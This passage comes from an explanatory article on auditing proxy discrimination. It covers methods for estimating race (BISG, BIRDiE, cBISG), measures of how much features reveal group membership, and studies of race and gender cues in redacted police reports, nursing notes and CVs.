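| Rich area: approves 70% of A and 80% of B. Poor area: 20% of A and 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Approves 80% of A and 40% of B in both areas | 40 | 16 | 6.4 |

Under the first policy, thresholding counts the 30 approved members of B in the rich area as members of A, and the 30 rejected members of A in the poor area as members of B. Both mistakes widen the estimated gap. Weighting estimates the gap correctly because everyone in the same area receives the same decision, whichever group they belong to.

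The third policy is the most worrying for an auditor because weighting misses most of a very large gap. The lender approves 68% of applicants in the rich area and 52% in the poor one. Weighting estimates A's approval rate as 0.7 × 68 + 0.3 × 52 = 63.2%, and B's as 56.8%. These estimates are wrong because weighting spreads each area's approvals evenly over its applicants, although the lender gave most of the approvals to A.

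Chen and colleagues proved that, in a large sample, the error in a group's weighted approval rate is

−(average covariance of membership and approval among people with the same proxy values) / (the group's share of applicants)

Under the third policy, the covariance for A in each area is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.084. Dividing by A's share, 0.5, gives 0.168, so the estimate is 16.8 points too low, which matches the table. The error is zero only if, on average, membership and approval are unrelated among people the auditor cannot tell apart. This holds when a model makes the decisions and the auditor's estimate of race uses all of the model's inputs. A lender's model usually uses income and credit history, which BISG does not.

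Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications, for which lenders had reported applicants' race. They used location alone to estimate race, because the public data contain no names. Thresholding exaggerated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. The size of the exaggeration depended on the threshold, which is arbitrary. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%, and the applicants who still had a label lived in the most segregated areas.

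Thresholding can also shrink estimated gaps between groups. Chasalow and colleagues showed this within a single area, where names determine the labels, assuming that outcomes don't vary by name among people of the same race. For example, if 20% of the people labelled A belong to group B, and 10% of those labelled B belong to group A, the estimated gap is 30% smaller than the true one.

Both effects appeared in the study by Xin and colleagues, who matched voters to average monthly car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and gender. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 higher than white voters'. Mislabelling alone would have reduced this gap to $1.71, because it mixed white voters with low premiums into the "Black" group. But the gap between the labelled groups was $3.42. A white voter in a ZIP code with many Black residents is more likely to be labelled "Black",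 and the data also give that voter the area's premium. For Asian voters, the gap shrank from $2.04 to $1.77.

A more cautious auditor can report the range of possible gaps. Under the third lending policy, the auditor sees 68 approvals in the rich area and 52 in the poor one. If as many of these as possible went to A, the gap would be 76 points in A's favour. If as many as possible went to B, it would be 44 points in B's favour. The data can't rule out either extreme, so the range is accurate but too wide to be of much use. Better proxies narrow it, as does knowing the race of some applicants.

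### BIRDiE: using surnames as an instrument

McCartan and colleagues' method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), produces a single figure by making a different assumption. Weighting assumes that among people with the same surname and address, race is unrelated to the outcome, which comes close to assuming away the discrimination an auditor is looking for. BIRDiE instead assumes that among people of the same race in the same area, surname is unrelated to the outcome. This allows race to affect the outcome directly. Economists would call surname an *instrument*, a variable that is related to race but affects the outcome only through it.

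To see why this helps, take one area and two surnames. People with the first surname are 10% A and 90% B, and the lender approves 44% of them. People with the second are 80% A and 20% B, and the lender approves 72%. If surname itself makes no difference, each approval rate is a mixture of the same two unknown group rates, *a* and *b*:

0.1*a* + 0.9*b* = 44%
0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 72%

The solution is *a* = 80% and *b* = 40%, a gap of 40 points. If equal numbers of people had each surname, weighting the same data would give a gap of about 20 points. Real data have thousands of surnames, so there are far more equations than unknowns. BIRDiE fits the equations with a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0 and 100% and can pool information across areas with few people.

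The researchers tested BIRDiE on party registration among a million North Carolina voters. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to be registered Democrats. Using the same BISG probabilities, weighting estimated the difference at 24.1 points, thresholding at 32.5, and BIRDiE at 48.5.

They then applied it to 17 million US tax returns from 2019, which do not record race. They estimated that 10.6% of white filers claimed the mortgage interest deduction, compared with 6.5% of Black filers, 4.6% of Hispanic filers and about 12% of Asian filers. Differences in how many people have mortgages could explain the gap between Black and white filers, but not all of the gap between Hispanic and white filers.

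BIRDiE's assumption fails if a decision-maker reacts to names, as when a manager rejects job applicants whose surnames sound foreign. It also fails if surnames reveal something else that affects the outcome, such as national origin within a broad racial category. McCartan and colleagues checked for this by sorting surnames into nine groups by origin. Party registration was still slightly related to surname group after they controlled for race and county, but adjusting for this changed the estimates by only about one percentage point on average.

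Marriage can cause larger errors. Asian women with white partners are less likely to register as Democrats than Asian women with Asian partners (35% versus 52% of those who register with a major party). Women in both groups often have their partner's surname, so surname predicts party even among Asian women. Dasanaike found that BIRDiE overestimated the gender gap in party registration among Asian voters, at 9.4 points instead of 5.2. Using maiden names where the files revealed them, and otherwise ignoring surnames that women shared with a partner, cut the error from 4.2 points to 1.2. However, the same correction made the estimated gender gap in turnout among Black voters less accurate. An auditor who compares groups by both race and sex should therefore produce estimates with and without the correction and report how much the result changes.

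### Learning from a sample with known race

If an organisation knows the race of some people in its data, it can adjust the estimates to its own setting. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, use the outcome itself as evidence. If a lender approves white applicants more often than Black applicants from the same area, then an approved applicant from that area is more likely to be white than an ordinary BISG estimate would suggest. Their method, contextual BISG (cBISG), uses the formula

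P(race | surname, place, outcome) ∝ P(race | place, outcome) × P(surname | race)

P(race | place, outcome) is estimated from the sample, which may contain only a few people from each area. cBISG therefore adds census counts to the sample counts, after multiplying the census counts by a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the census counts 5 white, 3 Black and 2 Hispanic people in a tiny area, and the sample contains 2 white, 3 Black and 1 Hispanic person who got a loan there. With a weight of 0.25, the combined counts are 3.25, 3.75 and 1.5. The estimated share of successful applicants who are white is then 38%, compared with 50% of residents in the census, and the estimated Black share is 44%, compared with 30%.

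A second version gives the BISG estimate, the outcome and other features to a machine learning model, which learns from the sample how to correct the estimate. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues report that both versions estimated disparities significantly better than existing methods on home loan and voter data. Like BIRDiE, cBISG assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome within each race, but BIRDiE does not require knowing anyone's race.

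The sample also has to resemble the people under study. Dasanaike and Imai trained their full-name model on voters in four southern states and found that it improved less for Hispanic voters in Florida, where they make up a larger share of the population than in the training states. A bank that used another bank's sample could have the same problem.

### Surveys, linkage and encrypted computation

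Asking people is the most direct alternative. Meta has surveyed users about their demographics, and US lenders may invite applicants to state their race voluntarily if they use the answers only to check compliance. But the people who answer may not be typical. In the loan example at the start, the adverse impact ratio was 0.25. If half of the approved applicants answered a survey but only a quarter of the rejected ones did, the approval rates among respondents would be 33% for G and 89% for the others, and the ratio would rise to 0.375. A survey may also include too few members of small groups, since a sample of 1,000 people might contain seven Native Americans.

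Linkage takes group membership from answers people have already given to another organization. A lender could send names, dates of birth and loan decisions to a national statistics office, which would match them to census records and return only the approval rate for each group, so the lender would never see anyone's race. This needs legal permission, and people who move or change their name are harder to match. McCartan and colleagues had to drop 22% of North Carolina's voter records because race was missing or they could not link the record to a second voter file. If the unmatched people differ from the rest, the estimates can be biased, as they can be by nonresponse in a survey.

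Encrypted computation lets two organisations calculate a total without either seeing the individual answers. In one scheme, applicants answer 1 if they belong to G and 0 if they don't. The applicant's phone splits the answer into two random-looking numbers, such as 6,314 and 3,687, which add up to 1 if we ignore multiples of 10,000. One number goes to the lender and the other to an auditor. The lender tells the auditor which applications it approved, and each organisation adds up its own numbers for those applications. The sum of the two totals, again ignoring multiples of 10,000, is the number of approved applicants who belong to G, but neither organisation learns who they are.

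The scheme protects people only if the lender and the auditor do not pool their numbers or publish totals for very small groups. It still depends on applicants answering. Chen and colleagues cited the lack of such secure protocols as one reason auditors had to impute race.

### The objection that guessing race is intrusive

Someone who leaves the race question blank may not want a bank to know the answer, but BISG estimates it anyway. The resulting file of estimated races could leak, or someone could later use it for marketing or to screen customers. Wrong estimates can be insulting, as when the method assigns a Hispanic woman to her husband's race. BISG also places everyone in census categories, including people who would reject them.

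The usual reply is that an audit needs only totals, not a label for each person. Weighting and BIRDiE don't require assigning anyone a race, and the auditor can delete the probabilities once the totals are ready. Chen and colleagues note that regulators may use imputed race to assess lending decisions, but lenders may not use it to make them. Refusing to estimate race can also leave discrimination undetected, which often harms the same people whose privacy is at stake.

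This reply is convincing for group totals if the organisation restricts access to the estimates. It is much weaker when the estimates affect what happens to individuals. Suppose a lender agrees to compensate its Black customers and uses BIFSG to identify them. At the error rates Xin and colleagues found in North Carolina, the lender would miss 35% of its Black customers, and 26% of the people it paid would belong to other groups.

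## Measuring how much the features reveal about group membership

Once auditors know or have estimated each person's group, they can measure proxy capacity, meaning how well the features reveal group membership. The result depends heavily on whether they examine features one at a time or together, and on whether they average over everyone or look for the people whose data reveal the most.

### Measures for one feature at a time

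The simplest measures of capacity are general statistics for the association between two columns. In the loan example, 240 of the 300 applicants in group G live in the North district, compared with 140 of the other 700 applicants.

*Correlation* measures how closely two numerical columns follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. If we write 1 for members of G and 0 for others, and 1 for North and 0 for elsewhere, the correlation is

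(240 × 560 − 60 × 140) / √(300 × 700 × 380 × 620) ≈ 0.57

*Cramér's V* also works for features with many categories, such as occupation. It compares the actual counts with the counts we would expect if the feature were unrelated to membership. G makes up 30% of applicants, so we would expect 114 members among the 380 people in North, but there are 240. Cramér's V combines the differences from all the cells into a number between 0 and 1. In a two-by-two table it equals the absolute value of the correlation, so here it is also 0.57.

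*Mutual information* measures how much learning a feature reduces uncertainty about group membership, on average. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Uncertainty about an applicant's membership is 0.88 bits before their district is known. Afterwards it averages 0.65 bits, because membership is still hard to guess in North (63% G) but fairly easy elsewhere (10% G). The mutual information is the difference, about 0.24 bits, or 27% of the original uncertainty. It can detect relationships that correlation misses. For example, if a group were concentrated among both the youngest and the oldest applicants, membership could have zero correlation with age despite having positive mutual information with it.

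All these measures are averages, so they can make a revealing feature look harmless. Weerts and colleagues calculated mutual information for the Adult census data on a scale from 0 to 1. The relationship column scored only 0.271 for sex, because the values other than "Husband" and "Wife" reveal much less and cover more than half of the people.

The overall association can also be modest when a feature reveals one group but not another. In a country where same-sex couples cannot marry, nearly all gay and lesbian people in a dataset would be recorded as "never married", while straight people could have any marital status. The overall association between marital status and sexual orientation would be modest. Weerts and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the full table of counts as well as the summary score.

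### The predict-the-attribute test

None of these measures, applied to one column at a time, can find a complex proxy. The usual solution is to train a classifier to predict the protected attribute itself:

1. Use the protected attribute as the label, in place of loan repayment or whatever the real model predicts.
2. Train a classifier on some of the records, using only the features that the real model will receive.
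3. Score the remaining records and calculate the AUC.
4. Repeat the test without particular features to see how much the AUC falls.

The third step uses new records because a flexible classifier can memorise the ones it was trained on. In the loan example, the AUC is 0.80 with district as the only feature.

The result of the test depends on the type of classifier. In the earlier example of two yes-or-no questions that identify everyone's group only in combination, a classifier that adds up weighted answers gets an AUC of 0.5, but a small decision tree gets 1. Weerts and colleagues recommend testing with the same type of model that will make the real decisions, so that the test can find whatever relationships the deployed model could use. A lender that replaces a linear model with a more flexible one should therefore repeat the test, even if the data have not changed.

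A high AUC is good evidence that the features encode the attribute, but a low AUC is weaker evidence that they don't, because a better classifier or more training data might have raised it. The AUC is also an average, so it can be low even if the features identify a few people with near certainty.

### Proxies that reveal only some people

Sharma proposes a test for these local proxies. The auditor divides a feature into regions, which are the categories of a categorical feature or, for example, ten equal-sized bins of a numerical one. The next step is to calculate the group's share of the people in each region. The feature counts as a proxy if the largest share reaches the threshold

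T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's base rate and B is the Bayes factor that the auditor requires. The formula is Bayes' rule rearranged to give the share of members in a region where the evidence for membership has strength B.

In the loan example π is 0.3, so T is 0.56 for B = 3 and 0.89 for B = 19. The share in North is 0.63, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of 4, so district is a proxy at B = 3 but not at B = 19.

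A fixed threshold, such as flagging any region where the group's share is 95%, would be simpler. But it would require far stronger evidence for small groups than for large ones:

| Base rate | T for B = 3 | T for B = 19 | Bayes factor needed to reach a 95% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 37% | 614 |
| 30% | 56% | 89% | 44 |
| 80% | 92% | 99% | 4.75 |

Sharma compared the test with several averages on 10,000 artificial records, 20% of them from the group. In the "smooth ramp", the group's share rose steadily with the value of the feature. In the "local pocket", nearly all the people in one tenth of the records belonged to the group, and in the "rare value", the same was true of 1% of the records. These are the results for the strongest version of each:

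| Feature | Largest group share | AUC | Correlation | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ramp | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Local pocket | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Rare value | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

With B = 19, the threshold was 0.83, so the test flagged all three features. The AUC and the correlation barely reflected the pocket.

This comparison somewhat understates what the AUC can detect. For the pocket, Sharma ranked people by the raw value of the feature, without training a classifier. The pocket was in the middle of the range, so ranking from low to high could not separate it from the rest. It contained about 48% of the group's members and 0.5% of everyone else, so a classifier that had learned its location would have reached an AUC of about 0.74. But for the rare value, even a perfectly trained classifier would have reached only about 0.52, because 95% of the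 group's members do not have that value.

The comparison also favored the new test because the pocket lined up with one of the ten bins. If a bin boundary had split the pocket in half, the bins on either side would each have had a group share of about 54%, and the test would have missed the pocket. Overlapping bins would solve this problem, but there would be many more regions to check, and more of them would pass by chance.

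Upstart, Sharma's employer, funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods. Sharma acknowledges that the paper presents the test from a lender's point of view.

On the Adult data, the test identified which values reveal each group. The table shows some results, with Bayes factors based on a cautious estimate of each share. At B = 19, every value in the table is a proxy except "married" and "born in the United States".

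| Value | Group tested | People with the value | Group's share of them | Bayes factor | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | Male | 19,716 | 100% | 2,502 | 0.80 |
| Married, civilian spouse | Male | 22,379 | 89% | 3.8 | 0.73 |
| Works in private household service | Female | 242 | 94% | 21 | 0.50 |
| Born in Jamaica | Black | 106 | 92% | 65 | 0.50 |
| Born in the Philippines | Asian or Pacific Islander | 295 | 95% | 362 | 0.58 |
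| Born in the United States | Asian or Pacific Islander | 43,832 | 1% | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Born in the Dominican Republic | Other race | 103 | 20% | 20 | 0.50 |

Being born in the United States had higher mutual information with the Asian or Pacific Islander group than being born in China, India, Vietnam or the Philippines. It is weak evidence against membership, but it applies to about 90% of the dataset. Being born in the Philippines is very strong evidence for membership, but it applies to only 295 people, fewer than 1% of the dataset. For an audit of the overall gap between groups, an average such as mutual information is more relevant, because a value shared by so few people can have only a small effect on that gap. The local test is more relevant if the audit asks whether a model could single out those 295 people.

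The Dominican result is harder to defend. Only one in five people born in the Dominican Republic chose the "other" race category, so a model that penalised this birthplace would mostly affect people outside that group. The test flagged the birthplace because 20% is far above the category's 0.8% share of the dataset. Requiring the same Bayes factor for every group can flag features like this when a group is very small, while requiring a fixed share can miss features that are strongly associated with such a group.

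### Adjusting a proxy instead of removing it

Lenders usually remove a feature that fails a proxy review and lose whatever it contributed to the model's accuracy, but sometimes a small change to the feature is enough. For example, the length of a person's credit history helps predict default but also reveals age, because only older people can have a very long one. A lender could cap the value at a certain number of years, which hides the oldest applicants' ages but keeps the difference between new and experienced borrowers.

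Sharma generalises this idea with a second model, the *adjuster*, which calculates a correction to the feature for each person. Training minimises

(largest group share in any region)² + λ × (average squared correction)

The first term trains the adjuster to break up regions where the group is concentrated. The second keeps the corrections small so that the feature still helps to predict the outcome. A larger λ makes the corrections smaller. Training uses smooth approximations of the regions and of the maximum, because sudden jumps between bins would leave the algorithm with no gradient to follow. Training also requires data on group membership, but afterwards the adjuster calculates each correction from the person's other features.

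Sharma tried this on 2018 census data from California, using a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. At B = 3, education was a proxy for the "some other race alone" category. This group made up 11.7% of the data but at least 29% of the people without a high-school diploma, just above the 28% threshold.

| Version of the education column | Bayes factor | Share of its contribution to accuracy kept |
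|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.2 | 100% |
| Light adjustment | 2.4 | 89% |
| Medium adjustment | 1.4 | 77% |
| Heavy adjustment | 1.2 | 51% |
| Random noise added instead | 2.6 | 11% |

A neural network produced these adjustments, and a model made of decision trees gave similar results. Even removing education altogether reduced the income model's AUC only slightly, from 0.896 to 0.887. On artificial data in which the proxy was a stronger predictor, the adjusted features kept between 68% and 90% of their contribution.

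The adjuster can work only if the other features jointly carry some information about the group, because it needs that information to tell whose values to change. The adjusted column may therefore pass the test while the same information remains available elsewhere in the table. The adjustment can also give two people with identical schooling different education values in the model, which a lender might struggle to explain to a rejected applicant. Sharma does not claim that adjusted features comply with anti-discrimination law, and notes that it is unsettled whether using group data this way during development is legal.

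### Do a thousand features reveal race?

The fairness textbook's argument implies that enough weak signals will reveal race almost perfectly, but the earlier calculation of this effect assumed the signals were independent. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues tested the claim on US primary care records in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (2023). They analysed 5.18 million of the dataset's 7.7 million patients, those who met their criteria, which included a surname and a self-reported race.

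The first model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, trained on the name and address probabilities that BIFSG uses. Later versions added features in stages: age, sex, marital status and state; language and smoking; insurance and visits; allergies and vital signs; and finally about 1,000 diagnosis codes and 55 types of procedure. The full model had 1,232 features, including indicators for missing data.

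The extra features raised the AUC only slightly, from 0.983 to 0.985 when every patient counted equally and from 0.893 to 0.907 when every racial group counted equally. The table shows the percentage of each group that the model identified correctly.

| Self-reported race | Share of patients | Name and address only | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75.5 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| Hispanic | 12.6 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
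| Black | 9.0 | 40.1 | 44.2 |
| Asian | 2.2 | 72.2 | 72.9 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.5 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.2 | 7.0 | 7.4 |

Even with all the features, the model missed more than half of the Black patients. The table also shows that AUC can be misleading for a small group. The full model's AUC for American Indian and Alaska Native patients was 0.84, but the model identified only 7% of them. Most of these patients scored higher for this group than a typical patient from another group did, but seldom high enough to make it the model's best guess. Cheng and colleagues therefore put more weight on precision (how many of the people assigned to a group belong to it) and recall (how many of a group's members the model finds).

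This is probably because health features overlap. Diabetes, high blood pressure and obesity often occur together, so once a model includes two of them, the third adds little. Cheng and colleagues deliberately favoured diagnoses that differ by race, but this did not solve the problem.

This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim, but weaker evidence on whether leaving out race is enough to make a model blind to it. The starting point was already very informative because it included names, which most decision models do not use. When Cheng and colleagues also ran the test without names and addresses, accuracy improved as they added features but never reached the level of names and addresses alone. They caution that results may differ in other settings, and they could not use everything in the records. Free text and images, for example, might reveal more.

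Features that predict group membership poorly on average can also contain local proxies. In the same data, 67 per 10,000 Black patients had a diagnosis of a sickle cell disorder, compared with about 3 per 10,000 other patients. The Bayes factor is about 20, which is enough to make the diagnosis a proxy at B = 19. About two-thirds of the patients with the diagnosis are Black, but more than 99% of Black patients don't have it, so it barely helps a classifier identify them.

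Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research on mortgage applications in Boston, in which the traditional inputs for pricing a loan predicted race better than ZIP codes did. This is consistent with their own result, because their model used names and areas much smaller than ZIP codes. The pricing inputs describe the individual applicant rather than the thousands of people who share a ZIP code. A lender that bars ZIP code as an obvious proxy but keeps the usual financial variables may therefore be removing the weaker predictor of race. It cannot easily remove the financial variables too, because it needs them to judge whether applicants will repay.

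### False alarms and misses

An auditor who checks enough features will mistake some unrelated ones for proxies. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with membership in group G, and the auditor uses it to divide the 1,000 loan applicants into 100 regions of ten people. Each region has about a 5% chance of containing six or more members of G, which is enough to pass the 56% threshold for B = 3. The chance that at least one region passes is over 99%. With ten regions of 100 people, that chance is practically zero, but the auditor could miss a small cluster of G members within a region.

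Sharma compares the threshold with a cautious estimate of each share, one that the true share exceeds with 95% probability. If six of the ten people in a region are members of the group, the estimate is only about 35%, so the region does not pass. Sharma also excluded values that fewer than 30 people had, including birth in Laos, which applied to 23 people in the Adult data, all in the Asian or Pacific Islander group. Weerts and colleagues had also doubted this result because so few people were involved. Chance alone is an implausible explanation, since the group makes up 3% of the dataset, but 23 people are too few to estimate the share precisely or to affect a model much.

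Searching for complex proxies makes the problem worse because there are many more regions to check. With 50 features divided into ten regions each, there are 500 regions for single features, 122,500 for pairs and 19.6 million for sets of three. Weerts and colleagues suggest methods that search only some of these regions. *Beam search*, for instance, keeps the most revealing single conditions and tries adding a second condition to each. It is much faster than checking every region, but it could discard the two yes-or-no questions at the first step because neither reveals anything alone. With any search method, the auditor should check the proxies found on records that were not used in the search.

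Very large datasets cause a different kind of false alarm. With a million records, a correlation of 0.005 is statistically significant but far too weak to matter. Statistical significance shows only that an association is unlikely to be due to chance, so the auditor also needs a minimum strength, such as a required Bayes factor.

Estimated group membership causes misses instead, because it pulls every region's share towards the base rate. In an example from Sharma, half of the people belong to the group, and the estimates average 0.9 for members and 0.1 for everyone else. A region that is really 95% members then appears to be

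0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%

At B = 19 the threshold is 95%, so the test would miss it. Lowering the threshold to 86% as well fixes this. To do so, the auditor needs a sample with known membership to measure the two averages, and has to assume that the errors are unrelated to the feature being tested. That assumption fails if the feature is also an input to the estimate. For example, testing ZIP code against BISG estimates would partly compare the ZIP code with itself.

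### Setting thresholds and risk tiers

Lenders have to decide which variables to allow even though they have no perfect threshold. Black and colleagues found that firms' methods of testing for discrimination vary widely. Reviewers often combine their own judgement with a check for features that are "highly correlated with a prohibited basis", but regulators have not specified what level of correlation is too high.

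Sharma's test could replace the informal green, yellow and red lists with two required Bayes factors, one for medium risk and one for high risk. If these were set at 3 and 19, the North district would be yellow. In the Adult data, being married would be yellow for men, and working in private household service would be red for women. This would make the labels more consistent, because the same rule would apply to numerical and categorical features and to large and small groups. But the two numbers are conventions. Statisticians often treat a Bayes factor of 3 as the minimum worth reporting, and Sharma uses 19 as an illustration.

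Reviewers could also calibrate the levels on features they already accept. Credit scores differ considerably between racial groups, but lenders and regulators generally allow them. A lender could calculate the Bayes factor for credit scores and be suspicious of any feature that reveals more about race. This would make decisions more predictable, but it would also build past judgements into the standard. If credit scores are an unfair proxy, every feature that reveals less about race would pass because it was compared with an unfair standard.

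A stricter definition, which Sharma attributes to the US Federal Reserve, counts a feature as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because of its association with the group. Credit scores would then usually be acceptable, because they help predict default among people of the same race. So would district in the version of the loan example where everybody in North defaults, because it predicts default perfectly within each group. Sharma objects that under this definition the same feature can be a proxy for one prediction task and not for another. The definition is therefore awkward for a company that wants to approve a variable once and use it in many models, but it takes account of why the lender wants the variable. A Bayes factor measures only what the variable reveals about group membership, so a reviewer still has to consider whether the lender has a good reason to use it.

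## Proxies in text, images and learned representations

A test of single features assumes that each column means the same thing in every row. In a table of loan applicants, the district column always holds a district. In a set of chest X-rays, the pixel at position (80, 120) might show a rib in one patient and lung in another, depending on how each patient stood. If each pixel is treated as a column, an image of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 columns, and a single one reveals almost nothing about race. Any information about race lies in patterns across many pixels, so nearly every proxy in an image is complex.

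Text is easier to turn into a table, because an auditor can count how often each word appears in each document and test the words one at a time. This finds obvious proxies, such as "waitress" in a CV. But word counts ignore order and context. The word "black" may describe a person or a car, and a writer's tone or dialect may not depend on any particular word.

### How a probe works

Before a neural network produces an output, it converts the document or picture into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called its *representation* of the input. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict the protected attribute from this representation. It applies the predict-the-attribute test to representations instead of the original features. The auditor runs the model on inputs from people whose group is known, saves the representation of each input, and trains the probe on these representations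 without changing the model.

A linear probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the numbers in the representation, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A non-linear probe, usually a small neural network, can also use combinations of the numbers. Some researchers look for individual features instead. For example, *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a representation into many separate features, to find features in Google's Gemma 2 models that predict that a patient is Black.

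If a simple probe succeeds, the attribute is present in a form that the rest of the model could easily use. This is evidence of proxy capacity, but not of proxy use. To establish use, the auditor needs the influence measures in the next section. Success with a very flexible probe is harder to interpret, because the probe may have computed the attribute from raw details that the model never combined. As with any predict-the-attribute test, failure is only weak evidence that the attribute is absent.

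### Police reports without names or race

A California law passed in 2022 requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police narrative that omits explicit mentions of race, people's names and descriptions of skin colour. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested bc2, a program they developed to redact the narratives. It uses a language model to replace these details with placeholders such as "[Victim 1]", and it also hides locations, hairstyles, and hair and eye colour, although the law does not require this. At least half of the state's prosecutors' offices use bc2, and it supported race-blind reviews of at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

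In a sample of 1,067 reports from across the United States, 98.2% contained at least one detail that the law requires prosecutors to hide, and only 3.3% still did after the program redacted them.

The researchers then measured how well a model could guess race after redaction. They used 1,445 reports, each with one arrested person whose race the report stated. A language model, Grok 4.3, scored each narrative on a long list of possible cues, such as names, clothing and neighbourhood. Scores ran from 0, for strong evidence that the person was white, to 100, for strong evidence that the person was not. A simple statistical model combined the scores into a prediction. To simulate redaction, the researchers dropped the scores for the cues it would hide. They calculated the AUC within each county because prosecutors know which county they work in.

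| Information available | AUC within counties |
|---|---|
| The full narrative | 0.821 |
| What remains after the redaction required by law | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2's wider redaction | 0.627 |
| Only county demographics, the alleged offence and basic facts about the narrative | 0.529 |

The last row is a realistic minimum, because a prosecutor has to know the offence. Measured from that minimum, the legally required redaction removes about 41% of the racial signal and bc2 removes about 66%. The remaining cues include speech, clothing, religious practices, jobs, criminal history, vehicles and housing. Some of these should probably stay. For instance, Walia and colleagues would keep a victim's words in African American English, because the prosecutor needs an accurate account of what the victim said.

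These results assume perfect redaction, so any details the program misses would make race easier to guess. The confidence intervals for the two kinds of redaction also overlap slightly, so the size of bc2's advantage is uncertain. Finally, the guesses came from Grok, and a prosecutor might be better or worse at noticing the cues.

As a check, the researchers also trained a second classifier on an OpenAI model's representations of the unredacted narratives, but its AUC was only 0.673. An auditor who took this result at face value might have wrongly concluded that the original reports, names included, revealed less about race than the legally redacted ones. The researchers attribute the low AUC to having too few reports (1,445) for the classifier to learn from.

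### Clinical notes

In *Write It Like You See It* (2022), Adam, Yang and colleagues collected nursing notes on about 58,000 Black and white patients at two hospitals and deleted words such as "Caucasian" and "African-American". Classifiers still predicted the patients' self-reported race with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York.

Some of the clues were medical conditions, such as asthma and sickle cell disease, which pointed to Black patients. Others reflected what the nurses chose to write down. "Bruising" and "reddened" pointed to white patients. There is no clinical reason for bruises to be rarer in Black patients, so nurses may be missing skin damage on darker skin. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the AUC in Boston only to 0.73.

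The researchers also asked 42 doctors to guess patients' race from ten redacted notes. The doctors were right 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. Adam and colleagues infer that human reviewers would not notice if a model relied on race, which seems reasonable. But the experiment does not show that the model was better than the doctors. The model had classified four of the ten notes correctly and four wrongly, and was unsure about the other two, so it would also have scored about 50% on them.

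A simulation showed how a model could use this information harmfully. The researchers invented a treatment that half of the patients needed, regardless of race, but that doctors gave more often to white patients. They then trained a model to recommend the treatment from the redacted notes. A racial gap of 10 percentage points in the training data led to a gap of 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a gap of 30 points led to one of nearly 10. The model reproduced only part of the bias because it could not identify race perfectly.

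### CVs with the names removed

Employers often remove names from CVs to prevent discrimination. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tested how much this hides, using CVs that people had sent to eight US technology firms. They matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had similar education, experience and skills, so that a classifier could not simply guess gender from occupation. Then they removed more and more information:

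| Removed from the CVs | Type of classifier | AUC for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also words such as "salesman" and "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same as in the previous row | Transformer | 0.82 |

Replacing the word-count model with a transformer, a neural network that processes words in context, recovered more than half of the information that redaction had hidden from the word-count model. An employer who tested anonymised CVs with word counts but screened them with a transformer would therefore underestimate how well the screening model could infer protected attributes.

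*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) replaced all names and pronouns in recommendation letters with female ones, and language models still predicted the applicant's gender correctly 63% of the time. Masking the most revealing words reduced their accuracy only to 60%.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested which lines of an anonymised CV reveal the most about ethnicity and gender. They wrote 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, which differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. One version might list Mandarin and a robotics club, and another Malay and baking. Google's Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone, but identifying gender accurately required more cues. Its F1 score for gender was 0.47 with languages only, 0.77 after adding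 activities, 0.86 after also adding volunteering and 0.98 after adding hobbies as well.

Hiding languages would not necessarily hide ethnicity. The researchers testing Gemini always removed the languages last, so the model never had to guess from the other lines alone, and "mosque volunteering" is a strong clue by itself. The cues were also deliberate stereotypes, which probably explains why hobbies mattered so much in this test, whereas removing them from the real American CVs made no difference to the word-count model.

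The details also affected decisions. Tan and colleagues asked 18 language models to score the CVs or compare them in pairs. The versions for Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, and those for Malay and Indian women did worst. An activity such as a robotics club might be a legitimate reason to prefer a candidate, but when a separate test of four models varied only the language, the Chinese version won most often in every model. Asking the models to explain their choices did not reliably reduce the differences.

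### Names and dialect

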